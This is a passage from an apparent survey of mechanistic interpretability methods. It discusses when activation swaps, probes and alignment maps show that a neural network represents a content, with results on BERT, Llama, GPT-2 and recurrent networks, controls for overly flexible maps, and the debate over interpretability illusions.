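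One of her examples is a version of BERT that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation assumes that some component of BERT represents parts of speech. Researchers can use each condition to test that assumption for a given layer.

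The researcher tests for information by training a probe to read parts of speech from the layer's activations. Low error on new sentences is enough to show that the activations carry this information.

To test for use, the researcher changes the activations so that probes predict the part of speech less confidently but predict everything else as before. If BERT's judgements get worse, it was using the information. Nobody knows how the later layers read the activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers and requires the change to affect every accurate probe that is a plausible stand-in. If the later layers were linear, for example, only linear probes would count. The other predictions must stay the same because several contents can share a vehicle. An edit meant to hide whether a noun is plural might also scramble BERT's analysis of the sentence, and a wrong answer would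 then be weak evidence that BERT was using the noun's number. Nobody can check every other property, so Harding suggests choosing the ones that might plausibly explain the result and comparing the edit's side effects with those of random edits.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activations so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun instead of a verb. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the layer had misrepresented the word. A layer with no information about parts of speech would not misrepresent the word, because it would not represent parts of speech.

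### Whether a forced error is a misrepresentation

Harding's test starts with a mistake that the network made by itself and tries to repair it. In a later paper, she, Geiger and Icard cause the error instead, setting the variable B₂ to the wrong value to show that it can misrepresent two smiling faces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also count a forced error. Their version of the condition requires only that copying activations from an input with a property makes the model more likely to mistake another input for one with that property. A successful interchange intervention can therefore meet the condition by itself.

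If someone holds a fuel gauge's needle at "full" while the tank is empty, the driver may set off and run out of petrol. This shows that the driver relies on the needle and takes that position to mean a full tank, but it doesn't show that the gauge ever goes wrong when left alone. Likewise, a forced error in a network is mainly evidence that the network uses the altered state. If the error also counts as misrepresentation, the third condition adds almost nothing to the first two, because an experimenter can take any state that carries information the network uses and force it into the value it normally has when the property is absent.

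However, it would be odd to deny that a vehicle has content because it is reliable. In the small hand-built network, h₁ and h₂ compare the first pair correctly on every input, so Harding's test has no errors to repair. Her condition requires only misrepresentation "in principle", and a forced error arguably meets it. But a forced error cannot explain why a network failed. Harding included the condition mainly because she thinks misrepresentation helps to explain a network's failures, just as its use of information helps to explain its successes.

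An experimenter also cannot always repair a mistake by copying. To correct the mistake with "waltzes", they might copy in the layer's state from a similar sentence whose noun BERT seems to handle well. Harding points out that this assumes BERT represented that noun correctly and represented everything else in the two sentences alike. The swap shows what would have happened if the layer had been in its state from the other sentence, but the explanation depends on what would have happened if the layer had represented "waltzes" correctly.

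Some philosophers drop the misrepresentation condition. Yetman argues that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, so tests for representation need not include misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets conditions for saying that a language model has beliefs, treats the condition as redundant for that purpose.

More seriously, the three conditions may not exclude contrived matches. In the circuit with D₁ and D₂, no variable records whether the second pair matches, and an experimenter can "set" B₂ only by changing the final answer. Geiger and colleagues nevertheless say that the circuit "patently" satisfies all three conditions. By Harding's original test for use, which is stricter, the circuit probably doesn't use B₂. The only step after D₂ copies it to the output, and a probe that works out B₂ by comparing D₁ with D₂ is a poor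 stand-in for that step. But this verdict depends on which probes we judge to be plausible stand-ins, and Harding doesn't give a general answer.

### Success on inputs nobody used to find the vehicle

The other condition is that we may claim a system represents something only if the supposed representation plays a pivotal role in how the system generalises. Geiger and colleagues attribute this argument to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, writing in 2007, and consider the restriction sensible when the aim is to predict what a system will do in new cases.

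Suppose a child can solve the puzzle about pairs with shapes and faces. If she does it by comparing the objects in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell up from down. Whatever plays the role of B₂ should now record whether the arrows match. If she fails with arrows, Geiger and colleagues conclude that her B₂ only ever meant "same" within some limited domain, at best. Testing on new inputs can therefore change what content we attribute to a vehicle, as well as how confident we are that it has any.

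They expect this kind of success only from vehicles that are "native" to the way the system works. A lookup table for sixteen inputs doesn't help an experimenter predict the result for a seventeenth. In theory, some contrived map works even for an infinite list of inputs, but an experimenter would need the right entry for every swap to build it, and has only a sample. A map learned from a sample is likely to work on very different inputs only if it captures something more general. How different the inputs have to be is a matter of judgement, since the maps that Sutter and colleagues learned for untrained models worked on new sentences but failed on new names.

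There is some reason to expect trained networks to have native vehicles for simple algorithms. Geiger and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise at about the time a general method replaces memorised answers in their hidden layers. If so, the shortest algorithm that describes a task may be close to the one the network learned. This is a reason to look for such an algorithm, but researchers still need to test each network individually.

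### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to use variables inside a language model to predict its mistakes on unfamiliar questions. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of the tasks was to name the person who received an object, as in the story about Juana, Kristi and the mango. The variable of interest records whether the recipient is the first or the second person in the story. Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, works as follows:

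1. DAS finds a subspace for the variable, using ordinary stories.
2. The experimenter gives Llama an unfamiliar story, for example one with names from another language, and records its state in that subspace.
3. They copy this state into several ordinary stories that Llama completes correctly.
4. They count how often Llama names the person in the position that the algorithm predicts.

If Llama worked out the position properly in the unfamiliar story, the copied state should have its usual effect in the other stories. A low count suggests that Llama reached its answer to the unfamiliar story in some other way, and that the answer is less likely to be right.

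The researchers compared this method with two others. One used Llama's *confidence*, the probability it gave to its own answer. The other was a probe on the prompt's last token, trained on ordinary questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.50. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions.

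| Task and change | Llama's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, with another currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recipients, with names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall, in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Multiple choice, with a distracting addition | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
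| Following an instruction, with new wording | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten altered tasks, and its average score was 13.84% better than that of earlier methods. On the price task, the probe scored 0.96 on ordinary questions and simulation scored 0.91, but when the currency format changed, the probe dropped to 0.63 and simulation only to 0.86. Llama's state contains many signs that an answer is correct, but most of them stop predicting correctness when the questions change. Those that remain reliable tend to be in the places where swaps affect the answer.

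The result is good evidence that swaps can find something that matters beyond the examples used in the search, but it has limits. The price score depends on reading the answer out of Llama's text, and a cruder version that used only the probabilities of the first few tokens was 0.62. In the multiple-choice task, the algorithm described only the format that the questions shared, so its success is weak evidence about how Llama represents law or algebra. DAS also searched only flat subspaces, so the experiment didn't test whether a contrived map would have predicted worse.

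A high IIA didn't guarantee good predictions either. Huang and colleagues found that the two scores generally rose together, except when IIA was close to 100%. Swapping some early-layer states had strong effects, but those states still predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because Llama computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They suggest that when two vehicles have similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that predicts mistakes better.

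### Finding the inputs on which an interpretation holds

An interpretation may also hold for some inputs and fail for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of input. They consider only inputs that the model gets right and link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

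They first tried this on a small language model trained to evaluate the formula "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is a simple condition that is true half the time. At one place in the network, DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. Nearly all the inputs in the well-interpreted group made "o₁ and o₂" false. For these inputs the answer is just o₃, which suggested that the subspace held o₃ rather than the final answer. The IIA is consistent with this, because if the three conditions are independent, a subspace that holds exactly o₃ would behave as if it held the final answer in 81% of swaps. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure to recover the whole formula, and could distinguish it from a different formula that always gives the same answers.

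Their second test gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked, for example, who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that Gemma finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs of inputs. The well-interpreted group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the rest were mostly about the fourth to the ninth. A classifier given only the position picked out new inputs on which IIA was 90%. IIA rose to 98% when the classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many components of which few are active at once. Gemma answered more than 98% of the questions correctly, so it must have used some other method for the middle statements. An experimenter who tested only the first three statements would have concluded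 that position explains Gemma's answers in general.

In the third test, Li and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that encodes the language people speak in a given city. IIA was only 14.3% overall, but it was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. The high scores are weak evidence of a vehicle, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", and copying a subspace that encodes nothing would do the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. A group of inputs supports an interpretation only if many of the swaps within it should change the answer.

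### A narrow range that hides the cause

We can identify the wrong cause even with a perfect score over a range of inputs. Imagine a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. A neuron m copies x₁, the output copies m, and x₂ affects nothing. Suppose we consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Now take an algorithm with three variables in a row, Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, each of which copies the one before. Match Y₁ to x₂, Y₂ to m and Y₃ to the output. On (0, 0) both the network and the algorithm give 0, and on (1, 1) both give 1. If the experimenter sets m to 1 on the input (0, 0), the output becomes 1. Setting Y₂ to 1 in the algorithm has the same result. Every other intervention on m agrees too, so within this range the algorithm is a valid abstraction, although it wrongly implies that x₂ causes the output. The mistake appears as soon as the two inputs differ:

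| x₁ | x₂ | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Restricting the algorithm to cases where x₁ = x₂ would make its predictions correct, but it would still use the wrong input. The better remedy is to change x₂ while holding x₁ fixed, as Woodward's theory of causation requires. This takes inputs from outside the original range, so new inputs are sometimes necessary to find out what causes what within that range, even when prediction is not the goal.

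No amount of testing removes the problem entirely. Suppose every input also includes a serial number, whose only effect is that the network adds 1 to its answer when the number is above 100. Tests with serial numbers up to 100 could never reveal this. An experimenter can at best choose new inputs that separate properties that usually occur together, and state the range of inputs over which the interpretation has passed these tests.

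### Degrees of generalisation and the explainer's interests

Whether a network encodes a content seems to be a fact about the network. But generalisation comes in degrees, and researchers have to decide how wide a range of inputs to test and how many failures to accept. Two researchers with different purposes could disagree about whether the same subspace encodes position without either being mistaken. Yetman similarly objects that Harding's conditions apply only relative to a task, which makes the claim that a network represents something less general and less explanatory.

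Harding accepts the consequence. She sees it as a virtue of her account that representation comes in degrees, and she thinks the threshold should depend on what we want to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say much the same about explanations of networks. Someone who wants to guarantee a model's behaviour may need a far more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

A defender can add that the network still determines the answer to whatever question a person's interests lead them to ask. Someone who cares only about the first and last statements in a list can say that Gemma uses position, and someone who cares about the whole list can't. Both should accept the same results for each part of the list, and they no longer seem to disagree once they say which part they mean. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar point about directions, that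 whether a network encodes a feature linearly can depend on the model, the place in it, the feature and the set of inputs.

This reply works well when a content holds over a limited but recognisable domain, such as "same" for shapes and faces. It works less well for very narrow domains, because it sets no point at which a limited content becomes no content at all. A defender can exclude the extreme case, the lookup table for sixteen inputs, by requiring some success on inputs outside the table. But the reply does not settle where to put the threshold between that case and the child who succeeds with arrows.

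Geiger and colleagues avoid the difficulty by making generalisation a requirement for good explanations, not part of the definition of implementation. But someone defending separate contents can't answer a sceptic with that definition alone. They have to include generalisation in the claim that a content has its own encoding, and then say which inputs the claim covers.

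## Which alignment maps the search should be allowed to use

Trivial matches arise when the alignment map is too flexible, so an obvious remedy is to restrict it, as most researchers already do. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), for example, uses only linear maps, because a match that needs a non-linear map is weaker evidence. But the definition of causal abstraction requires only that the map be invertible. If the only reason to prefer rotations, a kind of linear map, is that they exclude trivial matches, a critic can fairly say that the criterion's defenders chose the restriction to save it. A principled restriction would have to follow from how networks represent things.

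### The case for linear maps

Every neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives, which measures the state along a direction. If a layer encodes a content as a direction, a single neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step. The rest of the network may not use a more complicated code. For the puzzle about pairs, Sutter and colleagues used ten-layer RevNets as alignment maps for a network with only three hidden layers, so the maps could carry out more steps of computation than the network.

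Strictly, this is an argument for contents that the later layers can use, which may include more than directions. Most places in a language model are followed by many layers, which together can decode patterns that no single weighted sum can.

The score for rotations, which are linear maps, also rose roughly in step with Pythia's ability to identify who received the mango, while the score for a large RevNet did not follow that ability. A score that changes when a network acquires an ability is more informative than one that doesn't. But this is evidence about one content in one model. If the model had encoded some other content non-linearly, rotations would have missed it at every stage of training.

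Finally, simple maps leave less room for fitting. A direction in a layer with 4,096 dimensions has about 4,096 adjustable numbers, and a swap can only move the layer's state along that direction. Such a map can't hold a separate entry for every swap, as a lookup table does. But that is still a lot of numbers to fit with only a few hundred examples.

### A code that no rotation can separate

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found that some recurrent networks keep contents apart without giving them separate directions. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a single running state. The networks in this study had to read up to nine symbols, from a set of 30, and then repeat them. The largest networks gave each position in the sequence its own subspace. The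 smallest used the same directions for every position and stored later symbols at a smaller scale. The researchers call this an "onion" code because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

A toy version needs only two neurons and two letters. Let *a* be the direction (1, 0) and *b* the direction (0, 1), and multiply the first letter by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence "a b a" becomes

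(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.10)

The first activation is larger, so the first letter is *a*. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.10), so the second letter is *b*. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the third is *a*. The real networks can do something similar because each symbol they produce becomes their next input.

To change only the middle letter to *a*, an experimenter adds 0.1 × (1, −1), which gives (1.11, 0). To change only the first letter to *b*, they subtract 1 × (1, −1). Both edits move the state along the same line by different amounts. Copying the state's position along that line from another run would replace all three letters at once, and no other line isolates one of them. A rotation therefore can't separate the letters, even though they are as distinct as the digits of 472.

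Csordás and colleagues tested three kinds of intervention on the trained networks. Each score is the share of interventions after which the network produced exactly the intended sequence:

| Neurons in the network | Subspace for each symbol | Subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
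| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The first test was harder than the onion test because it could swap several symbols at once. The second test changed one symbol at a time, as the onion test did, and still failed on the smallest networks. A weakness in DAS probably doesn't explain this failure, since DAS succeeded on equally small networks that did not receive their own output as input.

A successful intervention doesn't identify the code by itself. As the last rows of the table show, the onion intervention also works on large networks, which have a separate subspace for each symbol. Independent evidence that small networks use the onion code comes from their *gates*, the numbers that control how much of each new symbol enters the state. In a small network all the gates close gradually and together, which produces the shrinking scales, while in a large one different gates close sharply at different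 positions.

The onion map is non-linear, but it isn't especially complex. For a network of 64 neurons, it uses 64 numbers for each of the 30 symbols and another four sets of 64 for the scales, which makes 2,176 in total. A rotation of the same layer has 2,016 free parameters. Restricting the search to linear maps therefore differs from restricting it to simple ones, and in this case it excludes the right map, which has only slightly more parameters than a rotation.

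### Assuming the format one wants to discover

An experimenter who used only rotations on the 64-neuron networks would have wrongly concluded that they store sequences without encoding any symbol separately. That conclusion would have seemed to support Ramsey, Stich and Garon's sceptic. A failed linear search is evidence against a separate linear encoding, but it is evidence against separate encodings of any kind only if we already have reason to think that the network would use a linear one.

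Sutter and colleagues ask what experiments can teach us about the linear representation hypothesis if the methods assume it. The reasoning is only partly circular, because a linear search can fail, as it did here. When it succeeds on held-out swaps, that is some evidence for a linear encoding. But a researcher who searches only for linear encodings will learn nothing about how many nonlinear ones there are.

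The evidence of non-linear encodings is weaker for pretrained language models. *Parasite Features* cites several papers from 2025 as part of a growing body of such evidence, including one by Kantamneni and Tegmark on how language models use trigonometry to add. But some of this work is evidence only against encoding each content along a single line. If a model arranges the months in a circle, the encoding takes up two dimensions, but the circle lies in a plane, and DAS can swap a plane as easily as a line.

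The carry in Llama-3.1-8B is a harder case for linear maps. Llama gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, but rotations do not isolate the carry well. Llama might encode it non-linearly or have no separate variable for it. *Parasite Features* reports that a slightly more flexible map does control the carry, but only by linking directions that Llama doesn't connect. Csordás and colleagues did not look for onion codes in transformers, but they suspect that these codes may be useful in large models, which have to pack many contents into a limited space.

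### What researchers learned from probes

Interpretability researchers had a similar argument about probes. A large probe may find information that a small one misses, but it may also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a state that keeps all the information about the input. Sutter and colleagues' theorem also relies on the assumption that layers lose no information.

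Hewitt and Liang's remedy was the control task with random labels. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45, so that "dog" might always be number 17, and trained new probes on those labels. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons got 97.3% and 92.8%, which shows that the larger probe can learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. With only ten hidden neurons, the non-linear probe kept its accuracy and its selectivity rose to 16.6, so limiting a probe's size can make it more selective even if it stays non-linear.

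In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) adapted the idea to DAS. Their benchmark has 29 tasks on English grammar, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match an earlier noun. For each task, they trained a single direction on 400 examples so that a swap along it would change the next word as predicted. In the control, they kept the same groups of sentences but replaced the two answers with unrelated words, "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she". No sensible mechanism in the model connects a man with the word "dog", so success on the control comes largely from training the direction.

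The effects are on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means that the swap had no effect. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS scored 9.95 and a direction from a linear probe scored 3.42. With the effects on the control subtracted, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe 3.79. Much of DAS's apparent advantage came from its ability to produce whatever answer it was trained to produce, even with a single direction, so linear maps need controls too.

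This changes how to interpret a high IIA. Suppose a model chooses between "is" and "are". An experimenter trains three maps to swap whether the subject is singular or plural, then trains the same kinds of map to make the model output "dog" and "give" instead.

| Map | IIA for "is" and "are" | IIA for "dog" and "give" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Small non-linear map | 97% | 35% | 62 points |
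| Large non-linear map | 100% | 98% | 2 points |

The large map scores highest in the first column, but the second column shows that it would probably have scored about 100% whatever answers the experimenter had asked for, so its score is little evidence about the model. The other two maps still give good evidence that the model has the content, though it is less clear which of them to prefer. The small non-linear map gains 7 points on the real task and 15 on the control, and the table doesn't show whether it gains because it describes the model better or just because it is more flexible.

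The control also has to test for the shortcut the experimenter suspects. *CausalGym*'s control keeps the grouping of the sentences, so it tests whether a map can attach arbitrary answers to a distinction the model already makes, not whether the map could have drawn the distinction itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a given hidden state will work. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

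A probe's success on random labels can come partly from the network, because the labels depend on which word is present and the network's states carry that information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that learned random part-of-speech labels with 74% accuracy and so looked unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite.

### Putting a price on complexity

Sutter and colleagues describe two other remedies from the debate over probes. One, which they trace to Pimentel and colleagues, is to report the best score at each level of complexity instead of choosing a single level. For alignment maps, this would show how complex a map has to be before it succeeds. In the largest Pythia model they tested, RevNets with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later in the model's training, while the eight-layer one did so from the start. Training evidently made the variable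 easier to reach, but the eight-layer score alone would not have shown this.

The other remedy, from Voita and Titov, is *description length*, which adds the bits needed to describe the probe to the bits needed to correct its mistakes. The same measure can be applied to maps. Suppose an algorithm predicts "yes" or "no", equally often, for 1,000 swaps. Listing the predictions takes 1,000 bits. A map with an IIA of 90% leaves about 469 bits of corrections, so if the map itself takes 200 bits to describe, the total is 669. A lookup table needs no corrections but has to contain all 1,000 answers, so it saves nothing. This excludes the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof without requiring maps to be linear, and it need not exclude an onion code.

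However, description length doesn't exclude a map that has learned to do the task itself. A general rule for finding the recipient in a story has a short description, even if it produces a million correct answers. The RevNets that succeeded on untrained Pythia models may have learned such a rule, at least for familiar names. Description length also depends on the notation. A notation designed for rotations will give onion codes long descriptions, so people who disagree about which maps to allow can end up disagreeing about which notation to use. There may be no principled way to choose a notation, although the choice matters little when one map is vastly longer than another.

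### Comparing with networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test that catches maps that do the task themselves. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis linked parts of its brain to the people's emotions. They had made a great many comparisons without correcting for chance. To avoid the equivalent mistake, an experimenter can apply the whole method, including the search, to copies of the network with random weights. With B random networks, the estimated p-value is

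p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three do, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the result is unremarkable no matter how high the IIA is.

The paper's own experiments use probes. On film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a review was positive better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than randomly initialised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison tests only whether training added information. Resetting a single block of layers, or using partly trained copies, would test something else.

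Earlier work on DAS shows why alignment maps need this comparison. Besides Wu and colleagues' result on a model with random weights, Arora and colleagues found effects in a newly initialised Pythia model. According to Sutter and colleagues, the original DAS experiments also gave above-chance results on random networks. All of these experiments used linear maps.

When a map scores 100% on both trained and random networks, as RevNets did with the story of the mango, the comparison can't reveal a difference even if one exists. It may help to test the map on names it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues did this, the map's IIA was low, so it had not learned a rule that works for any name. A random network may also be unfairly easy to fit, because training can discard distinctions that random weights preserve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls comparison with random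 networks a "low bar". The comparison also can't determine which of two algorithms a trained network uses when a flexible map fits both.

### What would settle the matter

The most direct test of a rule for choosing maps would use networks whose encodings researchers already know. Some would encode contents as directions, some as onion codes, and some would solve the same tasks without those contents. A good rule would select maps that find the contents in the first two groups and nothing in the third. Existing results cover parts of this test. Rotations identified the right algorithm in both networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to follow a known one, while RevNets did not. In Csordás and colleagues' smallest networks, rotations missed an encoding that a short non-linear map found.

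For pretrained language models, a useful finding would be a content that a short non-linear map can isolate but rotations cannot. The map would have to work on new kinds of input, fail on arbitrary answers and on random networks, and fit better than maps of the same size for rival algorithms. One convincing case would show that restricting the search to linear maps is too strict for these models as well. If careful searches for many contents found no such case, the restriction would have empirical support instead of being an assumption. Until then, a linear match that passes the controls is reasonable evidence for a separate content, but failing to find a linear match is much weaker evidence against one.

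## Whether an intervention can create the variable it appears to find

False matches can also arise with linear maps, even when the experimenter swaps only one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a swap can produce the change in output that an algorithm predicts by activating a pathway that does nothing in ordinary runs. They call this an *interpretability illusion*, because the swap creates the variable that the experimenter seems to have found.

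### A direction made of two unrelated parts

A swap along a direction changes the output only if the base and the source differ along that direction and later layers respond to changes along it. Makelov and colleagues point out that a direction can meet both requirements by combining two unrelated directions. One is *causally disconnected*, meaning its value never affects the output, though it may vary with the content the experimenter is looking for. The other is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but hardly varies in ordinary runs. Swapping along either one alone has little or no effect. In a swap along the direction halfway between them, the base and source differ because of the disconnected direction, but the swap also moves the activation along the dormant one, which can change the output.

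Their example is a network with one input x, three hidden neurons and one output. The weights into the hidden layer are (1, 0, 1) and the weights out of it are (0, 2, 1):

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x, which seems to pass through h₃. Neuron h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. Suppose the base input is 2 and the source input is 5:

| What the experimenter copies from the source | Hidden state | Output |
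|---|---|---|
| nothing | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 2) | 2 |
| h₂ | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| h₃ | (2, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the part along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3.5, 1.5, 2) | 5 |

In the last row, the source lies 5/√2 along the direction and the base lies 2/√2 along it. Moving the base by the difference adds 1.5 to both h₁ and h₂. The change in h₁ does not affect the output, but the output doubles the change in h₂, which adds 3 to the 2 that still arrives through h₃. The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction has an IIA of 100%, and testing it on new inputs would not reveal the problem.

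### Name order in GPT-2 Small

To find a real case, Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers, on indirect object identification. The task is to complete "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how the model does this. Attention layers consist of separate units called heads. At the last token, heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this record to pick out the other name. The MLP in layer 8 comes between the two groups of heads, but as a whole it contributes almost nothing to the task.

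Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find two directions for name order, both at the last token. One was in the activations of the layer-8 MLP's 3,072 neurons, and the other was in the 768-dimensional residual stream just after that layer. They tested both on names, objects, places and a sentence pattern not used in training. The base and source differed only in the order of the first two names, so "Mary" was the right answer to both, and a successful swap would make GPT-2 output "John".

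Their main measure uses *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next word. Mary's logit minus John's shows how strongly the model prefers "Mary". On average the difference is about 3.3, which makes "Mary" 27 times as likely as "John". The researchers report how much of this preference a swap removes:

fall = 1 − (difference after the swap) / (difference before the swap)

A fall of 0% means the swap had no effect, and a fall of 100% means the two names are equally likely. Above 100%, "John" is more likely than "Mary", and a negative value means the gap in favor of "Mary" has grown.

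| What the experimenters swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| the whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| the learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| the learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

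Swapping the whole MLP also replaces everything along the learned direction, yet GPT-2 becomes slightly more confident in the right answer. So the learned direction has its effect only when the rest of the MLP keeps its old values. The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, which means changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. The part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions is disconnected from everything later in the model, but removing it cuts the fall from 46.7% to 13.5%.

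Makelov and colleagues accept the residual-stream direction as genuine. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so they instead removed the part that does not affect the three main heads that use the record, and the effect hardly changed. They also found that the only heads whose output along this direction depends on name order are those Wang and colleagues had identified as recording it. However, this direction still has a larger effect than the whole state, and *Parasite Features* and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) both examine how a learned direction can exaggerate an effect.

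In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues ran an MLP with random weights alongside the real one and added to the model only the change that a swap made in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than before. Whether such a direction exists evidently depends more on where the MLP is than on what it has learned. Any MLP at that point receives the residual stream, so some of its activations vary with name order, and its output weights can write to any direction of the stream, including the one that later heads use. The researchers therefore expect to find false directions in every MLP that lies between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they found similar directions for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which may help explain why editing an MLP's weights can change a fact that the MLP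 doesn't store.

### Whether a good direction passes the same test

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test for a disconnected part would also rule out directions that everyone accepts, and they apply the test to h₃ in the three-neuron network.

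The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so movement at right angles to that vector doesn't change the output. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. With a base of 2 and a source of 5, using only the second part in the formula for a swap gives an output of 2.6 instead of 5. This removes four fifths of the effect, so h₃ looks like an illusion too.

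This result depends on whether the vector is scaled to length 1. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45, which weakens the swap. Makelov and colleagues swap along the whole line through the vector, which amounts to scaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5. This removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that scaling would make it larger. The false direction also gives 5 when scaled, and 3.2 when not, so the test can't tell the good direction from the false one in this network with either calculation.

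It can do so if h₁ and h₂ belong to a separate component, as GPT-2's MLP is separate from the residual stream that bypasses it. Then only the h₂ part of the false direction affects the output. Since h₂ is zero for both inputs, swapping it leaves the output at 2. Whether the result counts as an illusion therefore depends on how one divides the network into components.

Makelov and colleagues make a related point about their own example. They rotate the hidden layer to get new coordinates:

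u₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2
u₂ = (−h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃)/√6
u₃ = (−h₁ + h₂ + h₃)/√3
y = √2 × u₁ + √3 × u₃

On every ordinary input, u₁ is x/√2 and u₃ is zero. The supposedly false direction, u₁, now carries the input to the output. The second coordinate is disconnected, the third is dormant, and h₃ is a mixture of the second and third. The rotation swaps the roles of the good and false directions without changing what the network computes.

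Wu and colleagues think more than one algorithm correctly describes this network. In another set of coordinates, the network computes x − x + x, and an experimenter can treat either the first or the last term as storing the input. The two terms are not redundant copies, because replacing both with 5 when the input is 2 gives 5 − 2 + 5, or 8, instead of 5.

They also think a disconnected part is normal. In the three-neuron network, changing the input moves the hidden state along (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected neuron h₁. Training doesn't force the activations that vary with the input to be exactly those that later layers use, so a direction that follows this variation will usually have some disconnected part. Wu and colleagues agree that the MLP directions are probably common, but regard them as facts about the geometry of representations that a good method should discover.

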